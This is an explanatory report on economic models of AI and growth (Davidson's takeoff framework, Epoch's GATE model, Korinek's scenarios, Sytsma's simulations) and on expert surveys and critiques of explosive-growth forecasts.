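| Stock of ideas | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |
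| Stock of ideas in the long run, if research input stayed this much higher | +0.6% | +2.8% | +10% |

Even in the extreme scenario, where AI raises TFP by 13.4 percent, the additional ideas account for only about 0.4 percentage points of the gain. Nearly all the rest comes from AI doing existing tasks more cheaply.

One reason is that research in the model receives a share of GDP that does not depend on AI, so when AI raises GDP by 32 percent, research input also rises by 32 percent. In Davidson and colleagues' model, AI workers do research directly, and their number can grow several-fold as software and chips improve. Korinek and colleagues assume that research needs the same mix of goods as the rest of the economy, including physical work that AI can't do.

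The weak long-run response of ideas to research also limits the effect. With the model's exponents, each 1 percent increase in research input eventually raises the stock of ideas by only 0.35 percent. More ideas raise GDP, which pays for more research, but each round of this feedback is about a third as large as the last, so the feedback soon fades.

This second assumption would prevent an explosion even if AI greatly expanded research. If research input suddenly rose tenfold, the stock of ideas would at first grow by about 17 percent a year instead of 1.7 percent. Growth would then fall by half in a little over two years as ideas became harder to find. The stock of ideas would end up about 2.2 times as high as it would otherwise have been, but its long-run growth rate would not change.

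The response of 0.35 applies to the whole economy. The model has no separate software or hardware sector, where returns to research may be much higher, so it leaves out the technological loop that drives the six-year simulation.

New ideas in this model make people more productive at everything they do, but they do not improve AI or automate any tasks. Korinek and colleagues note that the cost savings they assume in effect already include any gains from AI improving itself. The extreme scenario, in which the saving on each task nearly doubles by 2030, could therefore include a large contribution from AI-driven AI research that the model does not count as research.

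The short horizon also lowers the estimate, because extra ideas accumulate over decades and the scenarios stop in 2030. For these reasons, Korinek and colleagues describe their estimate as probably a lower bound and say that the model cannot produce the explosive growth in Davidson and colleagues' paper. The two results are compatible because the 0.6 percent figure estimates how much a richer economy would gain by 2030 from spending more on ordinary research. It does not measure whether AI could speed up its own development.

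### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Evidence from AI companies was mixed in late 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

The head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic a month later. In a Financial Times interview published on November 29, he described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to design and train its successors, as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the same interview, adds that he linked it to faster releases. He also said Google would not remove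 human oversight entirely.

Both accounts could be accurate. "End-to-end" refers to the whole process of developing a model, and automating part of a process may barely speed up the rest. If AI instantly did 30 percent of the work on a new model and the other 70 percent took people as long as before, the project would go about 1.4 times as fast. AI could then help researchers a lot without starting an explosion.

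The equation for new ideas gives another reason why the two accounts may agree. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a lab needs more research input every year to maintain its pace. AI could provide much of that additional input while progress stayed steady, when it might otherwise have slowed. Progress can therefore be steady even if AI contributes a lot, though steady progress does suggest that AI's contribution has not yet exceeded the amount needed to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

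Faster releases are weaker evidence of faster progress than they appear, because a company can release more versions without its best model improving any faster. Google launched four Gemini 4 models within a few months, but they serve different purposes. Carbon is for hard problems that take long reasoning, Hydrogen is for quick everyday tasks, and Neon balances ability and cost. Kavukcuoglu also had a commercial interest in presenting the lab's progress as fast, while the October report was a safety assessment.

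A better test would compare how quickly a lab's AI improves with how many people and chips the lab uses. If progress accelerated while both stayed about the same, AI would be the most likely cause. But labs have been adding computing power very quickly, which could speed up progress even if AI did none of the research. The October finding still indicates that Google had not reached the point where the six-year simulation starts, with AI doing all software research.

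## Models that link computing power to automation and output

Most of the models described so far assume a pace of automation, but another group calculates it from spending on AI. In these models, investment buys computing power, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more investment. The models use AI's small share of spending today as an input because it indicates how much work AI already does and how far investment could still grow.

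### Davidson's two thresholds

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could readily do all of them. Davidson weighted each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means employers could profitably hand the task to AI within a year if they made this a priority. The thresholds therefore describe what AI could do, which may be much more than people use it for.

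Davidson measures AI progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If better algorithms halve the arithmetic needed to train a model, each chip counts as two. The unit is the floating point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, training an AI to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks would take 10^32 FLOP, and training one to do all of them would take 10^36, or 10,000 times as much.

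The evidence for the factor of 10,000 is weak. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and Davidson thought two more jumps of that size might be enough, which implies a factor of about 100,000. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest a factor of about 100. He considered any factor from 10 to 100,000,000 plausible.

AI developers can cross this gap by improving algorithms, using better chips or spending more:

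effective compute of the largest training run = efficiency of algorithms × computing per dollar × dollars spent

| How the estimate treats AI's own contribution | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model, no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model, AI speeds up research and GDP | 5 |
| Median of many simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

AI speeds up the transition to AI that can do all cognitive tasks, through the same technological and economic feedback loops described in the previous section. The transition takes 0.8 to 12.5 years in the middle 80 percent of simulations, and the median date for its completion is 2043.

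Davidson used AI's revenue to set his model's starting point. In 2023, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year, well under 1 percent of world GDP, so he assumed that AI did less than 1 percent of tasks. In the model, investment speeds up once AI can do 6 percent of tasks, when investors recognize its value. After that, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a limit, and worldwide spending on AI chips doubles about every three years.

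Investors have clearly recognized AI's economic potential, and their spending has grown faster than this. Capital spending by the five large technology firms that build most data centers was on course to nearly double in 2026. Revenue has lagged far behind. Davidson puts the world's labor income at about $50 trillion a year, so 6 percent of tasks would be worth about $3 trillion. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $131 billion in late 2026. AI may already be able to do 6 percent of tasks, but people are paying it to do only a small part of that work.

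### How GATE turns spending into automation

In Davidson's model, the growth of investment after the wake-up is an assumption. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates how much investment would be worthwhile. GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, covers the world economy from 2025 onward. It has three linked modules for computing power, automation and output.

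The computing module tracks the world's effective compute:

yearly change = existing effective compute × (software improvement − depreciation) + computing power of new chips × software efficiency

Better software makes existing chips more useful, while better hardware helps only when someone buys new chips. Software initially improves by 70 percent a year, and chips wear out or become obsolete at 30 percent a year, so effective compute would grow by about 40 percent a year at first even if nobody bought new chips. Research on both software and hardware follows the same kind of equation as new ideas in the previous section, but with a limit on how efficient each can become.

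Adding chips quickly is expensive because chip factories take about two years to build. With the default settings, increasing the number of chips by half within a year costs 3.75 times the added chips' normal price, and doubling the number costs ten times the normal price.

The automation module converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do:

share of tasks = 10% + 90% × (log *C* − log *C*₀) ÷ (log *C*₁ − log *C*₀)

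*C* is the effective compute behind the best AI model. The share of tasks AI can do stays at its starting value of 10 percent until *C* reaches *C*₀, which is about 10^30.5 FLOP by default. It reaches 100 percent at *C*₁, which is about 10^36.5 FLOP by default. Each tenfold increase in *C* between these thresholds adds 15 percentage points, so AI can do 25 percent of tasks at 10^31.5 FLOP and 40 percent at 10^32.5 FLOP.

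Erdil and colleagues chose the starting value of 10 percent partly to match the world's spending on computing, which had reached only about 0.1 percent of world output by the 2000s. The elasticity of substitution between tasks in GATE is about 0.6, so computers could be doing 10 percent of tasks while receiving only 0.1 percent of output. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo separately estimated that automation changed about 10 percent of the task content of production between 1987 and 2017, which also supports the starting value.

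A model can also do harder tasks if it runs for longer, for instance by generating many answers and choosing the best. In GATE, using 100 times as much computing to run a model makes up for a training run a tenth as large. At the limit of 100,000 times as much, the model's effective compute rises about 300-fold.

These settings make rapid automation possible almost immediately. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, while the AI chips available in the model can perform 200 times as much in a year, or 10^28 FLOP. If all the chips spent a year training one model, and that model then ran for as long as the limit allows, it would reach about 10^30.5 FLOP, the point at which new tasks become possible. In practice, companies need most of their chips for other things, and several companies train competing models.

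### From AI workers to output

Once AI can do a task, the number of "digital workers" doing it depends on how much computing the economy assigns to it:

digital workers = computing assigned to the task ÷ computing needed per worker

In the model, the easiest tasks need 10^15 FLOP per worker each year and the hardest need 10^24, which is somewhat more than an estimate of what the human brain does in a year. A digital worker is a perfect substitute for a person at any task AI can do.

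GATE then combines all tasks, using the task formula from the discussion of weak links, and adds capital:

output = technology × (combined tasks)^0.65 × capital^0.35

The model holds technology constant, so all growth comes from more capital and more workers, human or digital. An optional setting adds a fixed supply of land or other natural resources.

An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, new AI chips, research on chips, research on software, and all other investment. The planner also decides how much computing to use for training and how much for running AI. The aim is the highest possible value of:

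sum over all years of e^(−(*β* − *g*) × year) × (*c*^(1−*η*) − 1) ÷ (1 − *η*)

Here *c* is consumption per person and *g* is population growth, which is 0.25 percent a year. The discount rate *β* is 5 percent, so the planner gives less weight to consumption further in the future. *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, doubling a person's consumption reduces the value of an extra dollar to about 37 percent of what it was.

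The planner invests until another dollar spent on AI would add no more to this total than a dollar consumed today. The planner knows from the start that AI will eventually be able to do everything, so it invests an enormous amount.

### Why the planner invests $25 trillion

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the model's optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest data center plans announced by then, was worth $500 billion.

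Workers worldwide earn roughly $50 trillion a year, and full automation could add at least that much to annual output. If future output is not discounted, a $25 trillion investment would therefore pay for itself by bringing full automation forward by six months.

Much of the money would go toward getting chips sooner. Suppose the world normally buys enough chips each year to add half to its existing stock. Under GATE's adjustment costs, spending 100 times as much would buy only about five times as many chips. The planner accepts this waste because waiting a year would be even worse.

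Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a shorter introduction to the model, describes the immediate jump in investment as unrealistic. It puts the jump at 20 percent of world output and attributes part of it to the assumption that AI can replace physical workers without robots or other new equipment. A planner who had to build the robots first would gain less from buying chips right away.

### Why growth speeds up before full automation

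Potlogea and Ho give these results for the default model and for a version with added frictions, which make investment or job changes less smooth.

| Year or stage | Default model | With all three frictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | World output grows by 23% | – |
| AI can do 30% of tasks | Growth can exceed 20% | – |
| AI can do 40% of tasks | – | Growth is 12% |
| AI can do 50–70% of tasks | Growth can exceed 30% | – |
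| AI can do nearly all tasks | Growth is explosive | Growth is explosive |

Growth rises early because automation increases output in two ways. People move to the tasks not yet automated, which are in short supply, and the number of digital workers doing the automated tasks grows. Higher output then pays for more chips and other capital, which adds to growth in later years.

GATE's output equation gives an upper limit on the first two effects. The next table shows how much output could rise each time AI becomes able to do another 10 percent of tasks, if digital workers were unlimited and other capital stayed fixed.

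| Share of tasks AI can do | Rise in output if displaced workers move to other tasks | Rise in output if displaced workers stop working |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 20% | 21% | 13% |
| From 30% to 40% | 29% | 17% |
| From 50% to 60% | 45% | 25% |
| From 70% to 80% | 95% | 50% |
| From 80% to 90% | 214% | 100% |

If AI took over 10 percent of all tasks every year, economic growth could start above 20 percent. This scenario requires the effective compute behind the best model to grow about 4.6-fold a year.

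Potlogea and Ho conclude that weak links, which they call Baumol effects after the economist William Baumol, hold back growth less than skeptics believe. Their conclusion is partly supported by the arithmetic, since raising the share of tasks automated from 30 to 40 percent would still increase output by up to 15 percent with Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3 instead of 0.6.

But the pace of automation matters more than the elasticity. An economy that goes from 30 to 40 percent of tasks automated in one year automates a seventh of its remaining tasks. At Jones and Tonetti's historical pace of 1.7 percent a year, GATE's equation gives growth of less than 3 percent a year before any extra capital. Weak links look unimportant in GATE mainly because AI automates them so quickly. Whether it would do so in reality depends on the relationship between computing power and task automation, which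 has the least evidence behind it.

### What the frictions change

Epoch's researchers considered the default results too aggressive and added three optional frictions.

The first reduces investment in research. Companies usually capture only part of the value of their discoveries because competitors copy them. In the version that Potlogea and Ho tested, the planner acts as if a dollar of research achieved only what ten cents actually does. The planner never learns that the research works better than expected.

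In the second, the planner sees a 50 percent chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks and a 50 percent chance that it will eventually do all of them. This uncertainty disappears once AI can do more than 30 percent.

The third prevents people from changing jobs. Anyone whose task AI takes over stops working permanently, so nobody moves to the tasks still in short supply. Erdil and colleagues consider this extremely conservative.

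Lower research returns alone barely change the planner's investment in 2025. Adding uncertainty reduces it from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, which is still more than $16 trillion. With all three frictions, growth reaches 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

None of these frictions represents slow adoption by businesses. In GATE, an automated task can use as many digital workers as the available computing power can run, with no delay while firms reorganize or regulators give approval. Korinek and colleagues do model slow adoption, which would hold back output even if investors spent as much as the planner wanted and computing power arrived on schedule.

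### What outside economists object to

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin reviewed the model soon after its release in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. They put the probability of world growth above 20 percent in 2027 at about one in a thousand, both before and after reading the paper. Benzell estimated that perhaps a quarter of work needs no physical presence. AI would have to take over all of that work within two years to produce such growth, and robots could not spread quickly enough to do much of the rest.

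Fradkin and Benzell were most critical of the equation that turns computing power into automation. When Fradkin changed the setting for how early automation begins, the jump in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. He argued that nobody knows the right value for this setting, so a result that depends on it deserves little trust. When Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings available, growth still reached 10 percent in 2030. Benzell thought a tool for exploring scenarios should allow for one in which growth never takes off.

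Benzell and Fradkin also questioned the use of one elasticity for every pair of tasks. Trimming hedges and making coffee may have little to do with each other, while washing someone's hair and cutting it are steps in the same service. The tasks that limit output are the few that nothing else can replace, so an average elasticity can understate bottlenecks. Benzell therefore suggested using a value below the average.

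Automating a task also does not always save work. Fradkin pointed out that software now writes the transcript of their podcast, but without the software they would probably have no transcript. The task is new, so automating it has not freed anyone to do something else.

Another criticism concerned GATE's planner. Several companies train similar models in competition, so they duplicate some of their computing. If five companies split the training budget equally, the best model would have a fifth of the effective compute, and the share of tasks AI could do in GATE would be about 10 percentage points lower. Benzell thought this might delay automation by only a year, since computing power grows so fast.

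In GATE, a planner sets saving according to the preferences of one imaginary household that represents the whole world. Benzell would let users choose the saving rate instead, because automation moves income from workers to owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers do, and because governments can change total saving by running deficits.

Some omissions make GATE's predictions too conservative. In the model, technology outside AI never improves, so AI cannot discover a better drug or help a factory use its existing machines more efficiently. Potlogea and Ho report that some AI researchers object to this and to the model's lack of an explosion driven by software alone. Software can improve very quickly in GATE only if the whole economy also grows at extreme rates, such as more than 1,000 percent a year.

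Benzell and Fradkin praised GATE for separating the computing used to train AI from the computing used to run it, and for how it counts digital workers. Fradkin thought the model was mainly useful for helping economists and AI researchers state their assumptions in terms both groups could discuss.

### How far to trust the numbers

Epoch AI says in its guide to the online version that the results depend on the settings and are not its forecasts. It considers the general patterns much more reliable than the numbers. The program searches for the best plan by making repeated small changes and sometimes stops at a wrong answer, so Epoch AI advises users to change the settings slightly and see whether a surprising result persists.

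The figures for full automation need particular care. Erdil and colleagues note that growth levels off after full automation in models where all growth comes from adding workers and capital. Growth might not level off if AI also improved technology in general. They left this effect out partly because output could then grow without limit and the planner's problem would be hard to solve. Benzell found that the model's growth figures are no longer meaningful after full automation.

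Potlogea and Ho also considered 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They use GATE to argue that anyone who puts the chance of explosive growth this century below 1 percent or above 99 percent is too certain. That conclusion depends much less on the model's exact numbers, but GATE cannot provide evidence that AI will eventually do every task, because that is one of its assumptions.

### GATE's path compared with 2025 and 2026

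Actual investment has been far below the planner's. The five large technology firms spent $381 billion in 2025, about 0.35 percent of world output, while the optimal amount in GATE was 66 times as much. Their forecast for 2026 is $755 billion, or about 0.7 percent. Reasonable adjustments for other companies' investment and for spending unrelated to AI would not close the gap. Even the planner facing uncertainty and lower research returns would have invested more than 40 times what the firms did in 2025.

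Epoch AI was right, however, about the direction of spending on computing, which it expected to eventually exceed 10 percent of world GDP, about 50 times its level in early 2025. If the firms' spending keeps growing by 44 percent a year, the rate Wachter and Wachter estimate for 2027, it would reach that share around 2034.

Potlogea and Ho interpret the gap partly as evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They also mention other explanations, including future regulation or taxes, the cost of automating physical work, and the possibility that investors see mistakes in the model. Unlike real investors, the planner knows that full automation is possible, receives all the benefits, and can redirect a quarter of the world's output at once. Much of the gap probably comes from these assumptions, so it is weak evidence that companies should spend far more.

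Economic growth has not begun to surge as predicted either. The American economy, where much of the AI investment takes place, grew at an annualized rate of 1.6 percent in the first half of 2025 and 2.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026. To match GATE's default prediction, world growth would have to jump from its recent average of about 3 percent to 23 percent in 2027.

If that growth fails to appear in 2027, its absence will be little evidence about whether computing power leads to automation, because the prediction was based on investment that never happened. Training compute could still grow enough to test the automation equation more fairly. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that effective compute for training recently grew about ninefold a year. At that rate, the best models would reach GATE's threshold for new automation between mid-2027 and early 2030, depending on how much extra computing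 people use to run them. If the equation is right, AI should then become able to do roughly another 14 percent of all tasks each year. If it does but output barely increases, the more likely problem is slow adoption or bottlenecks that GATE leaves out.

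## How far the outcome depends on the assumptions

Every model described so far has uncertain inputs. In GATE, for example, one is the amount of computing at which AI starts taking over new tasks. How much a wrong input changes the outcome depends on how the model uses it.

### How errors pass through each kind of model

Models of tasks and adoption multiply their inputs together, so errors in those inputs multiply too. Compared with the substantial scenario, Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario raises the share of tasks that AI affects from 30 to 50 percent, the share of instances of those tasks that people do with AI from 40 to 60 percent, and the saving on each instance from 0.45 to 0.80 in logarithms. The product of the three inputs rises 4.4-fold, although each input less than doubles.

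Errors can also cancel. Suppose each of the three inputs is typically wrong by a factor of 1.65. If the errors are unrelated, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.4. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 4.5. Errors in the same direction seem likely, because a more capable AI would probably affect more tasks, save more on each one and attract more users.

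Revenue projections produce a date:

years to target = log(target ÷ current revenue) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The time needed to reach a revenue target depends on the logarithm of the target, so an error in the target changes the date much less than an error in the growth rate. An error in the growth rate matters most when growth is slow. Revenue takes about 10 years to grow 60-fold at 50% a year, and about 22 years at 20%.

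In feedback models, an error in the assumptions matters most when each round of the loop is about as large as the last, because it can then determine whether growth fades or explodes. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls this a knife edge and argues that the explosive forecasts of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu follow trivially from it.

The table shows what an error of 20 percent does in each case.

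| Model and result | Input 20% lower | Central value | Input 20% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and adoption: TFP gain in the substantial scenario, changing all three inputs | 1.7% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Revenue: years to grow 60-fold, starting from threefold yearly growth | 4.7 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Feedback: total effect as a multiple of the first round, if each round is 90% as large as the last | 3.6 | 10 | No limit |

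Twenty percent is a small error in this field. Estimates of the cost saving from AI alone range from 0.30 to 1.6.

The knife edge matters less in the short run than the last row suggests. If each round is 95 percent as large as the last, ten rounds add up to 8 times the first one. If each is 105 percent as large, they add up to 12.6 times. The first total eventually levels off while the second grows without limit, but after ten rounds they differ by a factor of only about 1.6. An economist who is unsure whether the rounds are shrinking or growing could still make a useful forecast for the first few years.

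### One formula, two forecasts

Two forecasts from 2024 show how errors or disagreements multiply. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66 percent in ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got almost 7 percent. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the two sets of inputs side by side. In the table, the last column starts from Acemoglu's 0.66 percent and replaces his inputs with Aghion and Bunel's one at a time.

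| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year gain after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 4.3% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 6.4% |
| Labor share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 6.8% |

The forecasts are 0.07 and 0.68 percentage points a year. The share of exposed tasks accounts for nearly half of this tenfold gap (measured in logarithms), and the share that firms could profitably automate accounts for a third.

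Acemoglu thinks even his own figure may be too high. Most early evidence on AI comes from tasks with a clear measure of success, such as transcribing audio. Many other tasks, such as diagnosing a patient's cough, depend on context, and people may not know for a long time whether they did them well. Allowing for these harder tasks reduces his estimate to about 0.5 percent. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), Korinek sees no sharp line between easy and hard tasks, and expects AI to handle increasingly difficult ones as computing power grows.

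Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect without the task inputs, by comparing AI with past technologies. If AI has the same effect as electricity had in Europe in the 1920s, it adds 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. If it has the same effect as the American digital boom of the late 1990s, it adds 0.8 points. Both figures are higher than their result from the formula.

The annual gain also depends on the length of the forecast. Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario has almost the same inputs as Acemoglu's and almost the same total gain, 0.7 percent. But it reaches that gain in six years instead of ten, so its annual gain is 0.12 points, compared with his 0.07.

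*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarizes 14 forecasts made between 2023 and 2025. Several low forecasts besides Acemoglu's use some of his numbers. Economists at the International Monetary Fund used his 23 percent in their forecast of 0.2 percentage points a year for Europe, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model used it in its forecast of 0.15 points a year for the United States. These two forecasts provide less independent support for his result than they seem to, because if 23 percent is too low, all three forecasts are too low.

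### Drawing the inputs at random

Another way to deal with uncertain inputs is to run a model many times, each time with inputs drawn at random from a plausible range. Economists call this a Monte Carlo simulation. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organization RAND, used it to compare two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World," AI only helps people work and do research. In "Agent World," it can also replace them:

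output = capital^*α* × [technology × (people + *ω* × AI agents)]^(1−*α*)

AI agents = *χ* × computing equipment

In both worlds, technology improves through research and the price of computing falls by 15 percent a year. Tool World has no AI agents, but in Agent World they can be researchers too.

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Work done by one AI agent, relative to a person (*ω*) | 1 to 10 |
| AI agents per unit of computing equipment (*χ*) | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
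| Share of GDP invested in computing equipment | 0.3% to 10% |
| Earliest year in which AI agents can start to multiply faster than their equipment | 2026 to 2030 |

The first three inputs are multiplied together, so the amount of AI labor that a year's GDP initially pays for can vary more than 300,000-fold between simulations.

Agent World's annual growth rate is on average 3.8 percentage points higher than Tool World's, with a median difference of 2.6 points. Agent World grows 4 to 6 percent a year on average. In about 2 percent of simulations, Tool World grows faster, because the agents are inefficient and the economy has too little computing power to run many of them.

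A few simulations with very fast growth raise the averages substantially. Over 20 years, an extra 3.8 points of growth would make Agent World about twice as large as Tool World, and an extra 2.6 points about 1.65 times as large. But Sytsma reports that Agent World is on average at least three times as large by 2045. This average is higher because Agent World's growth explodes in a few simulations, and in some of these it ends up several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World. The median difference is therefore a better guide to a typical simulation than the 3.8-point average.

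The choice of ranges also affects the result. Sytsma excludes agents that are less productive than an average person, which raises growth in Agent World. How often a simulation draws from each part of a range can matter as much as the range itself. For example, if a simulation drew *χ* evenly from 0.00001 to 0.01, about 90 percent of the draws would be above 0.001, compared with only a third if it drew evenly on a logarithmic scale.

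The number of agents per unit of computing and the share of GDP invested in computing best predict the difference in growth between Agent World and Tool World. AI's role in research also matters, but mainly when agents make up more than 90 percent of researchers. Agent World then grows at least 15 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045. When agents make up 10 to 50 percent of researchers, growth rises only a little.

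The simulations assume that the agents are safe and that the economy adjusts to them without disruption. Sytsma estimates that avoiding Agent World until 2045 would be worthwhile if it brought benefits, such as greater safety, equal to 1.2 to 2.8 years of today's GDP.

### Whether forecasters disagree about AI or about economics

Cunningham argues that the forecasters' main dispute "is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, economists and AI developers would expect similar growth if they expected similar AI. The forecasts he collected seem to support this, because growth is higher in those where AI does more work.

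| Forecast | Effect on growth (points a year) | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 | 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | 0.15 | Affects about 10% of GDP, later perhaps 15% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | Up to a quarter of current work, without robots |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 2.8 | Makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and speeds up innovation |
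| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 | Every task within 20 years |
| GATE, 2025 | 30 | Eventually every task |

(The figures are not strictly comparable. Some refer to productivity and some to output, and the last two are total growth rates.)

Korinek co-wrote two of these forecasts and, in 2026, the scenarios that reach 15.4 percent growth. His results differ so much mainly because his assumptions about AI differ. Ege Erdil, who led the work on GATE, does not personally expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. So some of the gap in the table comes from differences between models rather than differences in what people believe.

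The collection cannot settle the question, though. Many of the low forecasts start from what AI could do when they were written. The IMF economists looked only five years ahead because they thought their method would miss larger changes after that. These papers don't show what their authors would expect if AI could do almost everything.

### What a survey of experts found

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute and co-authors, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions and 401 members of the public, according to the institute's summary. Of the AI experts, 27 were from AI companies and 25 were policy researchers. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

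Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. Participants estimated the probability of each scenario and forecast growth under each one and overall. The table shows the average probabilities and median forecasts.

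| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of moderate or rapid progress | 61% | 62% | 55% | 59% |
| Growth in 2025–29, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Growth in 2025–29, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth in 2045–49, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth in 2045–49, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

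Economists and AI experts gave nearly the same probability of moderate or rapid progress in AI. They differed more about its effects, especially in the long run. Even the AI experts' median forecast was far below explosive growth.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also measures the sources of disagreement among economists. Differences in how much growth they expected from the same AI scenario accounted for 16.1 percent of the variation in their forecasts for 2030, while differences in how likely they thought each scenario was accounted for only 0.3 percent. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. The paper concludes that Cunningham is wrong and that economists disagree mainly about how much growth a given level of AI would produce.

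This result follows partly from how little growth the economists expected from rapid progress. The middle half of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 7 to 20 percent. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, moving from 7 to 20 percent raises expected growth by only about 0.13 points. If rapid progress instead raised growth to 30 percent, the same move would raise expected growth by almost 4 points. The probability of rapid progress therefore matters much more to the forecasts of people who expect it to cause an explosion in growth.

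The survey is also less informative about AI developers, because it included only 27 people from AI companies, and perhaps few of those with the most extreme views. According to the paper, seeing charts of past growth may have made participants cautious. Participants could also have imagined different AI when they read the same scenario, though their written answers suggest that most imagined something similar.

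Both sides are probably partly right. Published forecasts rest on very different assumptions about AI, but the survey shows that people who agreed about AI would still disagree about growth. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the gap comes from people's starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. The economists' written answers fit this explanation. Economists often cited past growth rates and the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity. Others mentioned aging populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

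Business leaders seem somewhat more optimistic than the economists. In a survey by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, summarized by Princeton (2026), 6,000 executives reported that AI had little effect on productivity over the past three years but expected it to double productivity growth over the next three. The economists' median forecast for labor productivity growth in 2030 was 2.0 percent a year, barely above the 1.9 percent in 2025.

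### The case against double-digit growth

*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) explains why an economist could expect extremely capable AI and still doubt that growth will explode. Moll and Imas believe that AI's abilities are already exploding, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline.

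Moll and Imas advise people to first estimate how much richer the economy will be in 15 years, then calculate the growth rate from that. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. One that grows by 16.6 percent a year becomes ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Moll and Imas expect that most people would forecast lower growth using this method.

The advice is useful, but growth does not have to be even. If the economy grew by 2 percent a year for five years and doubled by year 15, it would have to grow by 6.1 percent a year over the last ten. A large rise can also sound absurd and be realistic. At China's 9 percent a year, income per person rises more than 3.6-fold in 15 years. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote GATE, cites such catch-up growth and the accelerations of the distant past as precedents. They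 weaken the argument that such growth is too strange to happen, but they don't show that a rich economy could achieve it.

Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth. They argue that it would require five assumptions to hold together:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
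4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

The best reply to doubts about automation is that fast growth may not require automating the whole economy. Potlogea and Ho found that growth in GATE can exceed 20 percent when AI does only 30 percent of tasks. AI Frontiers adds that AI could speed up its own adoption by handling regulatory paperwork, which electricity and steam could not do. These replies address the breadth of automation more than its speed. GATE assumes that businesses use AI as soon as it can do a task, and the economists in the survey mentioned slow adoption more often than any other reason for modest growth.

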